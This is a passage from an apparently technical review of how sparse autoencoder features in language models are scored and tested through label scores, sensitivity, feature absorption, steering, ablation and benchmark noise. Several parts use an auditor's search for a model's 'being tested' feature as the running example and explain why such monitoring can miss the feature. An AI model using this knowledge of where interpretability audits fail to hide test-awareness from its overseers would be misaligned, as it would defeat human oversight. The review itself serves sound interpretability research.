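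The table shows how often some of the scores fell by more than 0.001 on real neurons from image and language models. Oikarinen and colleagues required a score to fall by that much more than 90% of the time on both tests, with similar results on simulated neurons. They treat the label as a prediction of activity, so their "recall" is called precision in the table, and their "precision" is called sensitivity.

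| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| AUC, concept predicting activity | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails |
| AUC, activity predicting concept | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
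| Correlation, half the sample from the strongest activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |

The failures of precision and sensitivity follow from their definitions. Precision is the share of active passages that carry a mark, so extra marks can't reduce it. Sensitivity is the share of marked passages on which the feature is active, so removing marks at random leaves it the same on average.

Accuracy fails because most concepts are rare, and this can be proved in a few lines. Let a feature match its concept perfectly, and let γ be the share of passages that contain the concept. Doubling the marks creates a disagreement on a further share γ of passages:

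accuracy = 1 − γ

overlap = γ/(γ + γ) = 1/2

F1 = 2γ/(γ + 2γ) = 2/3

Removing half of the marks also lowers overlap to 1/2 and F1 to 2/3, but lowers accuracy only to 1 − γ/2. Because γ cancels in overlap and F1, their penalties are the same however rare the concept is, while the accuracy penalty shrinks as the concept gets rarer. For a concept found in one passage in 10,000, a label twice as broad as it should be lowers accuracy by only 0.0001.

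Oikarinen and colleagues derived formulas like these only for scores that use yes-or-no values. Their simulations for correlation and AUC showed the same pattern. When more than 10% of inputs contained the concept, every score except precision passed the extra-label test, but SAE features are usually active on far fewer inputs.

The last row of the table matters for simulation because OpenAI originally computed its simulation scores on such a mixture of top-activating and random passages. Correlation is a sound metric, but it fails when the sample is weighted towards strong activations.

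These tests are easy to pass, since a fall of 0.001 is enough. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison on neurons with known meanings, mostly in the final layers of networks. They measured how well each score separated correct labels from incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while F1 and overlap reached 0.81. Sensitivity alone reached 0.80, even though it had failed the missing-label test. These results therefore support correlation more strongly than F1, at least for neurons of this kind.

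### Measuring sensitivity with new text

To find cases where a feature fails to activate when it should, a researcher needs relevant passages chosen without checking whether they activate it. For each feature, Tian and colleagues collected 15 short excerpts that activated it from two million tokens of text, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They then had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it.

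They deliberately gave the writer no label. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were often too general. Leaving the label out also means that a low score can't result from a badly worded description.

Their main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on the model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues call the 82 "many", though they are only 6% of the well-labelled features. The correlation between the two scores was 0.24, so a good label score is weak evidence of high sensitivity.

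To check whether the new texts resembled the originals, Tian and colleagues used human raters who did not know where each text came from. The raters judged 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the feature. So most of the failures seem to be due to the features rather than the texts.

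Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. The same trend appeared in seven SAE designs. These averages exclude features that were too rare or that stopped responding when Tian and colleagues shortened the text. In the largest SAEs, 79% of features were excluded, and a feature for something as unusual as a safety test could easily be among them.

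A more basic limit for an auditor is that the new texts resemble the feature's own examples, so they don't cover everything the label describes. If the feature in the worked example is active only on multiple-choice exams, the language model will write more multiple-choice exams, and the sensitivity will be close to 1. The feature's sensitivity to tests of all kinds, which the label "tests" covers, is still 0.48. To measure this broader sensitivity, the auditor has to collect or write many kinds of tests, including ones that look nothing like the feature's examples.

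*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) finds that scores rise as dictionaries grow from 4,000 to 65,000 features, which seems to contradict the result from Tian and colleagues. The benchmark uses no labels and instead compares feature activity on pairs of contrasting stories about the same subject. Its score takes the feature that differs most between the two stories, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain one that differs a lot. Tian and colleagues average over features. Both results can be true, because a larger dictionary can have better top features even if its typical features are worse. Gulko and colleagues also tuned their formula to agree with existing label scores, so their benchmark is not independent evidence for those scores.

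### Feature splitting and feature absorption

When a feature has a good label but low sensitivity, the cause is often feature splitting, in which an SAE spreads one concept over several features. Splitting can be harmless, for example if one feature covers algebra, another covers geometry, and both are labelled accordingly, but it is a problem when the boundary between features is arbitrary. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes two features that are each active on some mathematical terms, with no discernible difference between the two sets of terms. Each looks like a clean mathematics feature when examined alone, so scores that evaluate one feature at a time cannot detect the problem. Kim and colleagues therefore have experts compare pairs of similar features before judging any labels.

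In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one's role, so a feature for mathematics becomes silent on algebra. The sparsity penalty rewards this. Let *g* be the direction for mathematics and *s* the additional direction for algebra, both of length one and at right angles. A passage about algebra has the activations *g* + *s*, and an SAE can rebuild them in two ways:

- One feature points along *g* and another along *s*. Both are active with strength 1, so their activities add up to 2.
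- The second feature points along *g* + *s* instead. It rebuilds the passage alone with strength √2, or about 1.41, and the mathematics feature stays silent.

Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a lower penalty. Training an SAE that keeps only the *k* largest entries similarly favors the second solution, because it uses one entry rather than two.

The mathematics feature can still get an excellent label score, because all of its activating passages are about mathematics and random inactive passages rarely include algebra. A careful person who read the examples would also write that label. But an auditor who used the feature to check whether a model was doing mathematics would miss every algebra problem.

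Zhang and Wang describe a related pattern, which they call sharding, in which two features have nearly the same direction and carry the same information but are active in different contexts. In an SAE trained on Pythia-160M, one feature was active on "the" 316 times and another was active on possessives such as "whose" 57 times, but they were active together only seven times. Yet adding either direction to the activations made the same next word more likely in most of the 18 prompts tested. Someone who labeled these features from their inputs would describe them as two different concepts.

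One remedy is to pool the features and count the concept as detected when any of them is active. If a second feature in the worked example were active on 45 of the 52 concept passages that the first one missed, and added two false alarms, the pair would have a sensitivity of 0.93 and a precision of 0.96. But pooling can also lower precision without raising sensitivity. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of agents that play a game, notes that features may make the same correct detections but different false alarms. Two features active on the same 48 concept passages, with two separate false alarms each, have a pooled precision of 48/52, or 0.92, and no gain in sensitivity. An auditor therefore needs marked passages to decide which features to pool.

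### Scoring features without a label

A low label score can come from a bad feature or a bad label. Paulo and Belrose (2025) try to separate the two in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* by scoring features without labels. In their main method, intruder detection, a person or a language model reads five short passages. Four activate the feature with similar strength, and one, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The score is how often the reader picks out the intruder, and guessing gives 20%.

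Human readers were right 65% of the time on 56 features from SmolLM2, a small language model, and 78% of the time when the passages came from the top tenth of activity. A third of the features scored above 80%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked the features much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.85. Paulo and colleagues had reported lower correlations with human ratings for fuzzing and detection, but the comparison favors the new study because its humans and language model did the same task, while those in the earlier study did different tasks.

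The human evidence is also limited. The readers were Paulo and Belrose, and they saw only 10 to 20 sets of passages for most features. On a smaller sample of 40 features, the two readers' scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one reader's and 0.69 with the other's. This supports using a language model to do the task, but it is weak evidence about how outsiders would judge the features or how well the method would work on larger models.

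A second method also does without the large language model. It uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers, then checks whether the passages that activate the feature have similar lists. It is fast, but its results were mostly close to chance, and its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48.

Intruder detection can help an auditor judge whether a low label score is due to the label or the feature. If readers can't find the intruder, the passages probably have no pattern that a better label could capture. If they can find it but the label scores low, the label is more likely at fault and is worth rewriting. A variant of the method can also show that a feature's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. A Llama model shown four passages that activated a feature very strongly and one that activated it very weakly picked out the weak one 51% of the time. A label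 written from the strongest passages may therefore not describe the weak ones.

However, intruder detection has the same blind spot as the detection score. The four matching passages all activate the feature, and the intruder does not. If the intruders in the worked example were drawn at random from the inactive passages, one of the 52 silent cases would appear about once in 190 rounds, and the reader's resulting mistake would look like ordinary error.

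An intruder-detection score doesn't show an auditor what a feature is about. Readers could find the intruder equally well for a feature active on safety tests and one active on ordinary homework. Swapping the labels of those two features wouldn't change either score.

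## Steering and ablation tests of a feature

Steering and ablation test two causal claims implied by a feature's label: that the model uses the feature, and that changing it changes only the labelled concept.

### How to steer a feature

The simplest method adds the feature's direction to the activations, *x* + *αmv*, where *m* is a typical scale for the feature and *α* is the chosen strength. Another method, clamping, sets the feature's activity to a fixed value. The experimenter computes the list of feature activities *z*, replaces the chosen feature's entry *z*_f with *αm* to get a new list *z′*, and decodes it:

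x′ = Dz′ + c + e, where e = x − x̂

The term *e* is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the SAE failed to rebuild. Because *z′* differs from *z* in only one entry, the formula simplifies to

x′ = x + (αm − z_f)v

Clamping therefore also adds a multiple of the feature's direction, but the amount depends on how active the feature already is. If the feature's highest activity is 10 and *α* is 5, clamping sets the activity to 50, which adds 46 units of the direction where the activity is 4 and 50 units where the feature is inactive. Setting *α* to 0 gives ablation, *x* − *z*_f*v*, which changes nothing where the feature is inactive.

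Leaving out the error term *e* changes the activations even at zero strength, and the change can be large. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one kind of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B that explained only 78% of the variance in the activations. Without the error term, the other 22% would be lost before any steering. They add the error term back. The formula in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), leaves it out, so part of any change in the model's outputs may come from poor reconstruction. This matters less when the paper compares features from the same SAE, because the same error is missing for each feature.

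Steering strengths are hard to compare between papers because papers define them differently. Mueller and colleagues clamp a feature at five times its highest activity in the training data. Arad and colleagues add a multiple of the highest activity any feature reaches on the input. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, try fixed values from 100 to 575.

### The steering score

Several of the studies below use a score from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering. The model answers ordinary instructions while the experimenter steers it towards a concept. A language model then rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether the concept is present (*C*), whether the answer relates to the instruction (*I*), and whether the text is fluent (*F*). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the ratings:

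steering score = 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The steering score is 0 if any rating is 0. Suppose the instruction is to write a poem and the concept is baseball. A fluent text full of baseball but only loosely related to the request might get *C* = 2, *I* = 1 and *F* = 2. Its steering score is 3/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5, compared with a plain average of 1.67. If the text were unrelated to the request, *I* would be 0, so the steering score would be 0, while the plain average would be 1.33.

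For each concept, Wu and colleagues sampled ten instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. They used five of the instructions to choose the best strength and reported the score on the other five. With every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the instruction, so the best strength is a compromise.

The score accounts for irrelevance and bad English, but it doesn't measure changes to other concepts. If steering towards baseball also made every poem cheerful and put it in the past tense, the text could still get three ratings of 2. A high steering score is therefore not evidence of steering selectivity. This matters in practice because *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier work in which SAE steering improved a targeted safety behaviour but made the model worse at unrelated tasks.

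### Label scores and steering scores in 90 SAEs

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better labels also steer better. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they averaged the label score and the steering score separately over 100 random features, then compared the two rankings of the SAEs using the Kendall correlation.

The correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also had the better steering score in about 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest (0.54) among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token. Among SAEs with 520 or more active features per token, it was slightly negative but indistinguishable from zero. These correlations are between averages for whole SAEs, so they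 provide little evidence about whether a particular well-labelled feature will steer well.

To find the features that steer best, Wang and colleagues then amplified each feature on a neutral prompt, "From my experience," and measured how much the probability of the most likely next word changed. This test does not involve the label. Keeping only the features with the largest changes raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B. They also tried several subsets for each SAE and kept the best, which probably inflates the gains a little.

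They report that the correlation between label quality and steering vanishes among these selected features. But their figure of −0.07 is the correlation of the label score with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a better-labelled SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, so the gain is unrelated to the labels, yet the better-labelled SAE still scores twice as high. The label scores are also averages over random features, not scores for the selected ones. The weak overall correlation is good evidence that label scores are a poor guide to steering, but it is still unclear whether they are useless among the best steering features.

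### Detecting a concept and controlling it

Arad and colleagues suggest that the correlation is weak because most features that detect a concept in the input don't control it in the output. To measure this, they use the logit lens, which multiplies each feature's direction by the weights that the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes.

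The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, take the highest-ranked token from the list, and compute

(1 − rank/vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this quantity over the unsteered model. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to produce one of the listed tokens.

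One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

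The same division appeared in random samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while the last third showed the reverse. Few features scored high on both. A language model that writes labels from activating text will therefore often give a good label to a feature that has little effect on the output.

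The two roles may overlap more than these scores imply. An input score of 0 means only that the tokens that activate the feature are different from the tokens it promotes. The "hair" feature might be active on words that usually come before "hair", which is also a pattern in the input. No short list of tokens corresponds to a concept such as "being tested", so neither score measures it well.

AxBench results support the distinction without relying on token lists. The table gives averages over two layers in each of two models. The detection column shows how well each method identifies texts that contain the concept.

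| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE feature that detects the concept best | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Replacing the labelled feature with the best detector made detection much better and steering slightly worse. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but steered worse than either kind of SAE feature.

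Arad and colleagues report that dropping features with low output scores makes SAE steering two to three times better, but they are comparing their results with the scores that Wu and colleagues published. Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered scores on Gemma-2-9B were already higher, at 0.293 and 0.387 in two layers. Filtering raised them to 0.546 and 0.470, which is an improvement by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. Filtering also removed the concepts attached to the rejected features, so some of the improvement may come from keeping easier concepts.

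Jørgensen and Hansen found less of a gap between detection and control. They labelled features with topic tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, choosing the tags that best matched each feature's activity. For several of the sites, the resulting features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters. Removing the output-score filter made little difference. Features chosen for detection can therefore control the output too, at least when they match their tags unusually well. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best pairs of features and tags, and simple topics such as "baseball" may also be easier to steer towards. The labels also improved steering by prompt.

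A driving model provides another counterexample. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited camera images to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians. The features that responded most to these edits also tended to increase braking when steered. Detection and control may be more closely linked in a system whose main response to a red light is to brake than in a language model, which can use a word from its input in many ways.

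### Clean features with side effects

Mueller and colleagues tested directly whether disentangled features have selective effects. They generated sentences from a grammar, so they knew each sentence's correct values for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. They could also make two values, such as science and positive sentiment, occur together more often than chance in the training data.

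Several kinds of SAE were trained on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. One kind, the sparse shift autoencoder, learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. The SAEs had high DCI scores for disentanglement and informativeness but low scores for completeness. Most features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe typically needed about ten features to come close to its best performance.

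These results led Mueller and colleagues to expect selective steering. If steering failed, they thought, it would be because a single feature held too little of its concept. They chose the feature that correlated best with each concept value, clamped it at five times its highest activity, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure the change in every value's log-odds. (An increase of 1 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

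Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in value *j* when they steer the feature chosen for value *i*. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out every value of *i*'s concept because, for example, making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative. Selectivity is high if the feature changes its own value much more than other concepts. Independence is high if a value responds much more to its own feature than to features chosen for other concepts. Both scores can exceed 1 because the denominator doesn't include the target's own change.

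The table gives the averages, with the best single result in brackets, for SAEs trained with a correlation of only 0.1 between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE | Model | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Pythia-70M | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) |
| ReLU | Gemma-2-2B | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| Top-*k* | Pythia-70M | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) |
| Top-*k* | Gemma-2-2B | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
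| Sparse shift | Pythia-70M | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) |
| Sparse shift | Gemma-2-2B | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |

Steering moved the target in the right direction, but it also moved unrelated concepts, which the researchers had not expected. For a feature representing the past tense, the other three concepts have nine values in total. If steering changed all nine as much as the past tense, selectivity would be 1/9, or 0.11. A selectivity of 0.29 would mean an average side effect of about 38% of the intended effect, and 0.84 would mean about 13%. The features are far from selective, but they do much better than steering that moves everything equally.

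The scores also depend on how many concepts the experimenter measures. If the experimenter measured twice as many unrelated concepts, with similar side effects on each, selectivity would fall by half even though the feature was the same. Selectivity is therefore useful for comparing features on the same set of concepts, but it has no fixed threshold for a good result.

Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9, the selectivity of the top-*k* SAE fell from 0.84 to 0.53 on Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 on Gemma.

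The difference between detecting and controlling features doesn't fully explain these results either. In a second experiment, the researchers picked the features with the greatest estimated influence on the final-layer probes. Steering these features produced larger effects but slightly lower selectivity. A feature that strongly affects its own concept can also strongly affect other concepts.

### Why additive effects need not be selective

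Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They steered two features separately, added the two effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. The sum matched the joint effect almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and model in their results.

It may seem that features which don't interact must control separate things, but a small example shows otherwise. Suppose feature A correlates best with positive sentiment and feature B with the past tense:

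| Feature steered | Change in positive sentiment | Change in past tense |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +3 |
| B | +1 | +4 |
| Both | +4 | +7 |

The effects add up perfectly, so there is no interaction. But steering A changes the tense as much as the sentiment.

The reason is easiest to see if the rest of the network is roughly linear. A probe's reading is then *w·x* plus a constant, for some list of weights *w*. Adding *a* units of A's direction and *b* units of B's changes the reading by

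a(w·v_A) + b(w·v_B)

This is the sum of the separate effects whatever the directions are. Selectivity also requires *w·v*_A to be close to zero for every concept except A's own. Additivity depends on how close to linear the path from the feature to the output is, while selectivity depends on which outputs the feature affects.

Additivity is still useful, because it lets an experimenter predict the effect of steering two features together from tests of each one alone. But additivity was guaranteed for the sparse shift autoencoders, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, where the probes are also applied. No part of the network lies between the steering and a linear probe, so the effects have to add up. The results for the other SAEs are more informative, since they come from steering a middle layer.

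### Features that are silent when they should be active

Ablation can also fail simply because the feature was never active. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies this in a small artificial network that compresses 32 known factors into eight dimensions. The network represented 22 factors well and dropped the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 features on the network's activations and matched each factor to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. For each factor, Bal then gave the network inputs containing only that factor, ablated the matched feature, and compared the drop in the factor's output with the average change in the other outputs.

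In a deliberately degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features had no effect, compared with two of the 22 in a well-trained one. Bal calls features with no effect causally inert. None of the 17 in the degraded SAE was active on any of the 500 inputs that contained its factor, so ablation had nothing to remove.

The abstract overstates the result for the degraded SAE. It describes up to 77% of features as inert despite passing the usual test of recovery, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The 77% is 17 of 22 features, but only one of those 17 passed the test. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of the computation, three of the 18 features that passed were inert in the degraded SAE, as were two of 22 in the well-trained one.

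The two failures in the well-trained SAE are more surprising, because their directions matched almost perfectly, with cosine similarities above 0.999. The repeat run showed that the network had stored pairs of factors as opposite directions on one line, and that the SAE had learned one feature for each line. An SAE feature can't have negative activity, so it was active for one factor in the pair and inactive for the other. The matching ignored signs, so the feature counted as a match for both.

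Such features are inert under ablation but not under steering. When Bal pushed one to a negative value, the silent factor's output rose by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. "Causally inert" is therefore too broad a name for these features, which would be useless for monitoring the silent factor but very effective for steering it.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the concept's estimated direction, and one of those features was never active on the concept's examples. Seven features are far too few to estimate how often this happens in real models. But if ablating a feature labelled "being tested" doesn't change a model's behaviour, an auditor should first check whether the feature was active at all, which takes almost no effort.

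### Activations outside their normal range

Strong steering can produce activations that never occur on real text, and the model's response to these may reveal little about how it normally works.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls the dangerous case a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under an intervention. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(*u* − 20), where *u* is the activity of a feature whose maximum on real text is 10. On real text, the unit always outputs zero, so it plays no part in the model's normal behaviour. If an experimenter clamps the feature at five times its maximum, *u* is 50 and the unit outputs 30. If the unit promotes the labelled concept, steering will succeed through a mechanism the model never normally uses. If it promotes something else, steering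 will seem to have a side effect the feature doesn't normally have.

Some of the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found at five times the maximum could be of this kind. The additive effects don't rule this out, because a hidden pathway that depends on only one feature would leave the effects additive. Measuring selectivity at naturally occurring strengths would be a better test.

An unnatural activation can be harmless, since later layers may ignore the unusual part. But *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a test for telling harmless activations from harmful ones can't be checked against known answers.

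Researchers can at least check how far an intervention moves the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for three kinds of intervention on Google's Gemma 3. The changed activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, and their lengths differed by at most 10%. The paper concludes that the interventions stayed within the natural range.

That check is weaker than it sounds, because natural activations at the same positions were so alike that 90% of pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000. A similarity of 0.997 is an angle of about 4 degrees, while 0.99 is about 8 degrees, so an intervention could meet the 0.99 threshold and still be well outside the usual variation. The paper's other control is more convincing, because general disruption would not explain its result. The interventions moved the activations about equally far at several token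 positions but had the effect at only one of them.

### How the experimenter reads the effect

Mueller and colleagues measured the effects of steering with probes rather than from the model's text, though they also show a few examples of steered text. The probes were accurate on ordinary sentences and at chance on concepts they were not trained for. But a probe can give weight to directions that the model does not use, and these probes had not been trained on steered activations, so some of the measured side effects may never appear in the text. The probes can also miss changes in the text that none of the four concepts covers.

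The AxBench score uses the text itself but relies on a language model to judge it. Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the judge gave a concept rating of 0 to text that was about the right topic or a closely related one. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one such mistake reduces an answer's score to 0.

### Which feature the experimenter picks

When a concept is spread over several features, the result of a steering or ablation test depends on which feature the experimenter chooses. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, for several steering methods and tasks, that the features with the best statistical match to a behaviour were not the best ones for steering it. Its results suggest including related features into which the SAE has split the concept.

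Features also differ in how much steering they need. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) predicted this partly from how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. On Qwen3-8B, the same measurements predicted whether a feature could be steered, but not how much steering the responsive ones needed. Using one strength for every feature may therefore miss an effect in some features and push others far outside their normal range.

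Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and say that AxBench used one value for all. But Wu and colleagues state in the AxBench paper that they also chose the strength separately for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's higher scores are therefore more likely to come from their choice of features and labels than from how they tuned the strength.

The choice of feature matters most when an intervention fails. If steering or ablating one feature labelled "being tested" has no effect, the model may still use another feature for that concept. A successful intervention is easier to interpret, but it shows only that the feature can change the output at the strength the experimenter used.

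## How much disagreement is measurement noise

Two scores for the same SAE can conflict because each score varies from run to run. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured this variation in SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs.

### What SAEBench measures

Sparse probing trains a probe on only the *k* features that best distinguish texts with a concept from texts without it, then measures the probe's accuracy. The original version uses five datasets. A later version, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each probe's regularisation.

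Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a deliberately biased probe. For example, if every doctor in the training texts is a man and everyone else is a woman, a probe for doctors can rely on gender instead. The experimenter ablates the *N* features (usually ten) most associated with gender and tests the probe on balanced texts. The score is the fraction by which the ablation narrows the accuracy gap between the biased probe and an unbiased one.

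Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses probes for four related classes, such as four professions. The experimenter ablates the *N* features whose removal most harms one probe. The score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the other three.

RAVEL tests whether an edit can change one of the model's answers, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as the city's language. The cause score measures whether the targeted answer changes, and the isolation score measures whether the other answers stay the same. The disentangle score is their average. Chanin's appendix swaps the descriptions of isolation and disentangle, but the published numbers fit the definitions given here. SAEBench also has a label score, which it averages over 1,000 random features.

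### The smallest reliable difference

Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE with 65,000 features, trained on Gemma-2-2B, and changed only the random seed. The seed determines the random choices in a test, such as which features it samples. Any spread in the results is therefore noise.

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
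| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| Label score | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 features ablated | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features ablated | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column answers a practical question: if someone runs a test once on each of two SAEs, how far apart must the scores be before the difference is unlikely to be noise? If a single run has variance σ², the difference between two independent runs has variance 2σ². With σ known exactly, 95% of differences between equally good SAEs would fall within 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ. But σ has to be estimated from five runs, so the multiplier must come from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is 2.776 instead of 1.96. With *s* as the estimate of σ, the threshold is

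2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

Suppose one SAE has a label score of 0.839 and another has 0.850. The difference of 0.011 is below the threshold of 3.93 × 0.004, or about 0.016, so a single run of each is not enough to show that the second SAE is better.

Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold. For *S* runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula replaces √2 with √(2/S) and uses 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. With three runs, the threshold is 2.3*s*, or about 0.009, so a difference of 0.011 between three-run averages would be reliable. (The paper prints 1.6*s* for three runs and 1.0*s* for five, but its formula gives 2.3*s* and 1.5*s*.) The noise varies up to twofold between SAEs, so these thresholds are only a rough guide for other dictionaries.

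RAVEL's disentangle score is much less noisy than the two scores it averages, cause and isolation, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If these varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. The actual figure is 0.001, so when one rises, the other must fall by almost the same amount. An auditor who wants to know whether an edit leaves other concepts alone needs the isolation score, for which the smallest reliable difference is about 0.07.

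### Scores checked against known features

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chanin therefore trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. Each SAE had 4,096 features. Chanin measured true quality as the average cosine similarity between an SAE's directions and the known directions matched to them, a version of the mean correlation coefficient. The table gives the rank correlation between this quality and three of the scores. Label scores and RAVEL need real text or a real language model, so Chanin could not test them this way.

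| Score | Few features used | Many features used |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for one true feature (1 or 16) | +0.70 | +0.49 |
| TPP (10 or 500) | −0.03 | +0.60 |
| SCR (10 or 500) | +0.65 | −0.64 |

TPP scores at the usual setting of ten features were unrelated to true quality. SCR did well at ten features, but at 500 it tended to rank better SAEs lower. Even at ten, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin built this dictionary from the 4,096 most frequent true directions, with exactly the right activity for each.

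The paper does not explain this ranking, but a fixed *N* may be part of the reason. If a perfect dictionary represents gender in one feature, ablating ten features also removes nine others, some of which the probe may need to recognise doctors. A worse dictionary that spreads gender over ten features would not have this problem. With *N* at 500, nearly all the ablated features would be unrelated to gender in any good dictionary.

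Sparse probing passed this check, but its scores cluster near the maximum. With 16 features, its accuracy for single true features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, even though their true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. It is more useful for identifying a poor SAE than for choosing between two good ones.

### Scores over the course of training

In the remaining check, Chanin repeatedly scored four SAEs as they trained on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each. The SAEs were deliberately varied in design and sparsity. TPP with 50 or more ablated features fell during training for all four, and SCR with ten ablated features fell for two. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that training made the SAEs worse.

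This check assumes that longer training improves features, which better reconstruction suggests but does not prove. However, SCR and TPP also did badly against the known directions, a test that does not need this assumption. Chanin recommends against using either metric, and the combined evidence supports that, at least for the settings that failed.

The SAEs in a second group were much more alike. All used the Matryoshka design, which trains smaller dictionaries nested inside a larger one, and the four variants differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three random starts. Only seven of the 34 measures showed differences between variants that were clearly larger than chance, and four of those seven came from the basic reconstruction tests. For nine measures, a different variant scored best in each of the three random starts. If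 every winner were random, we would expect this for about 13 of the 34 measures.

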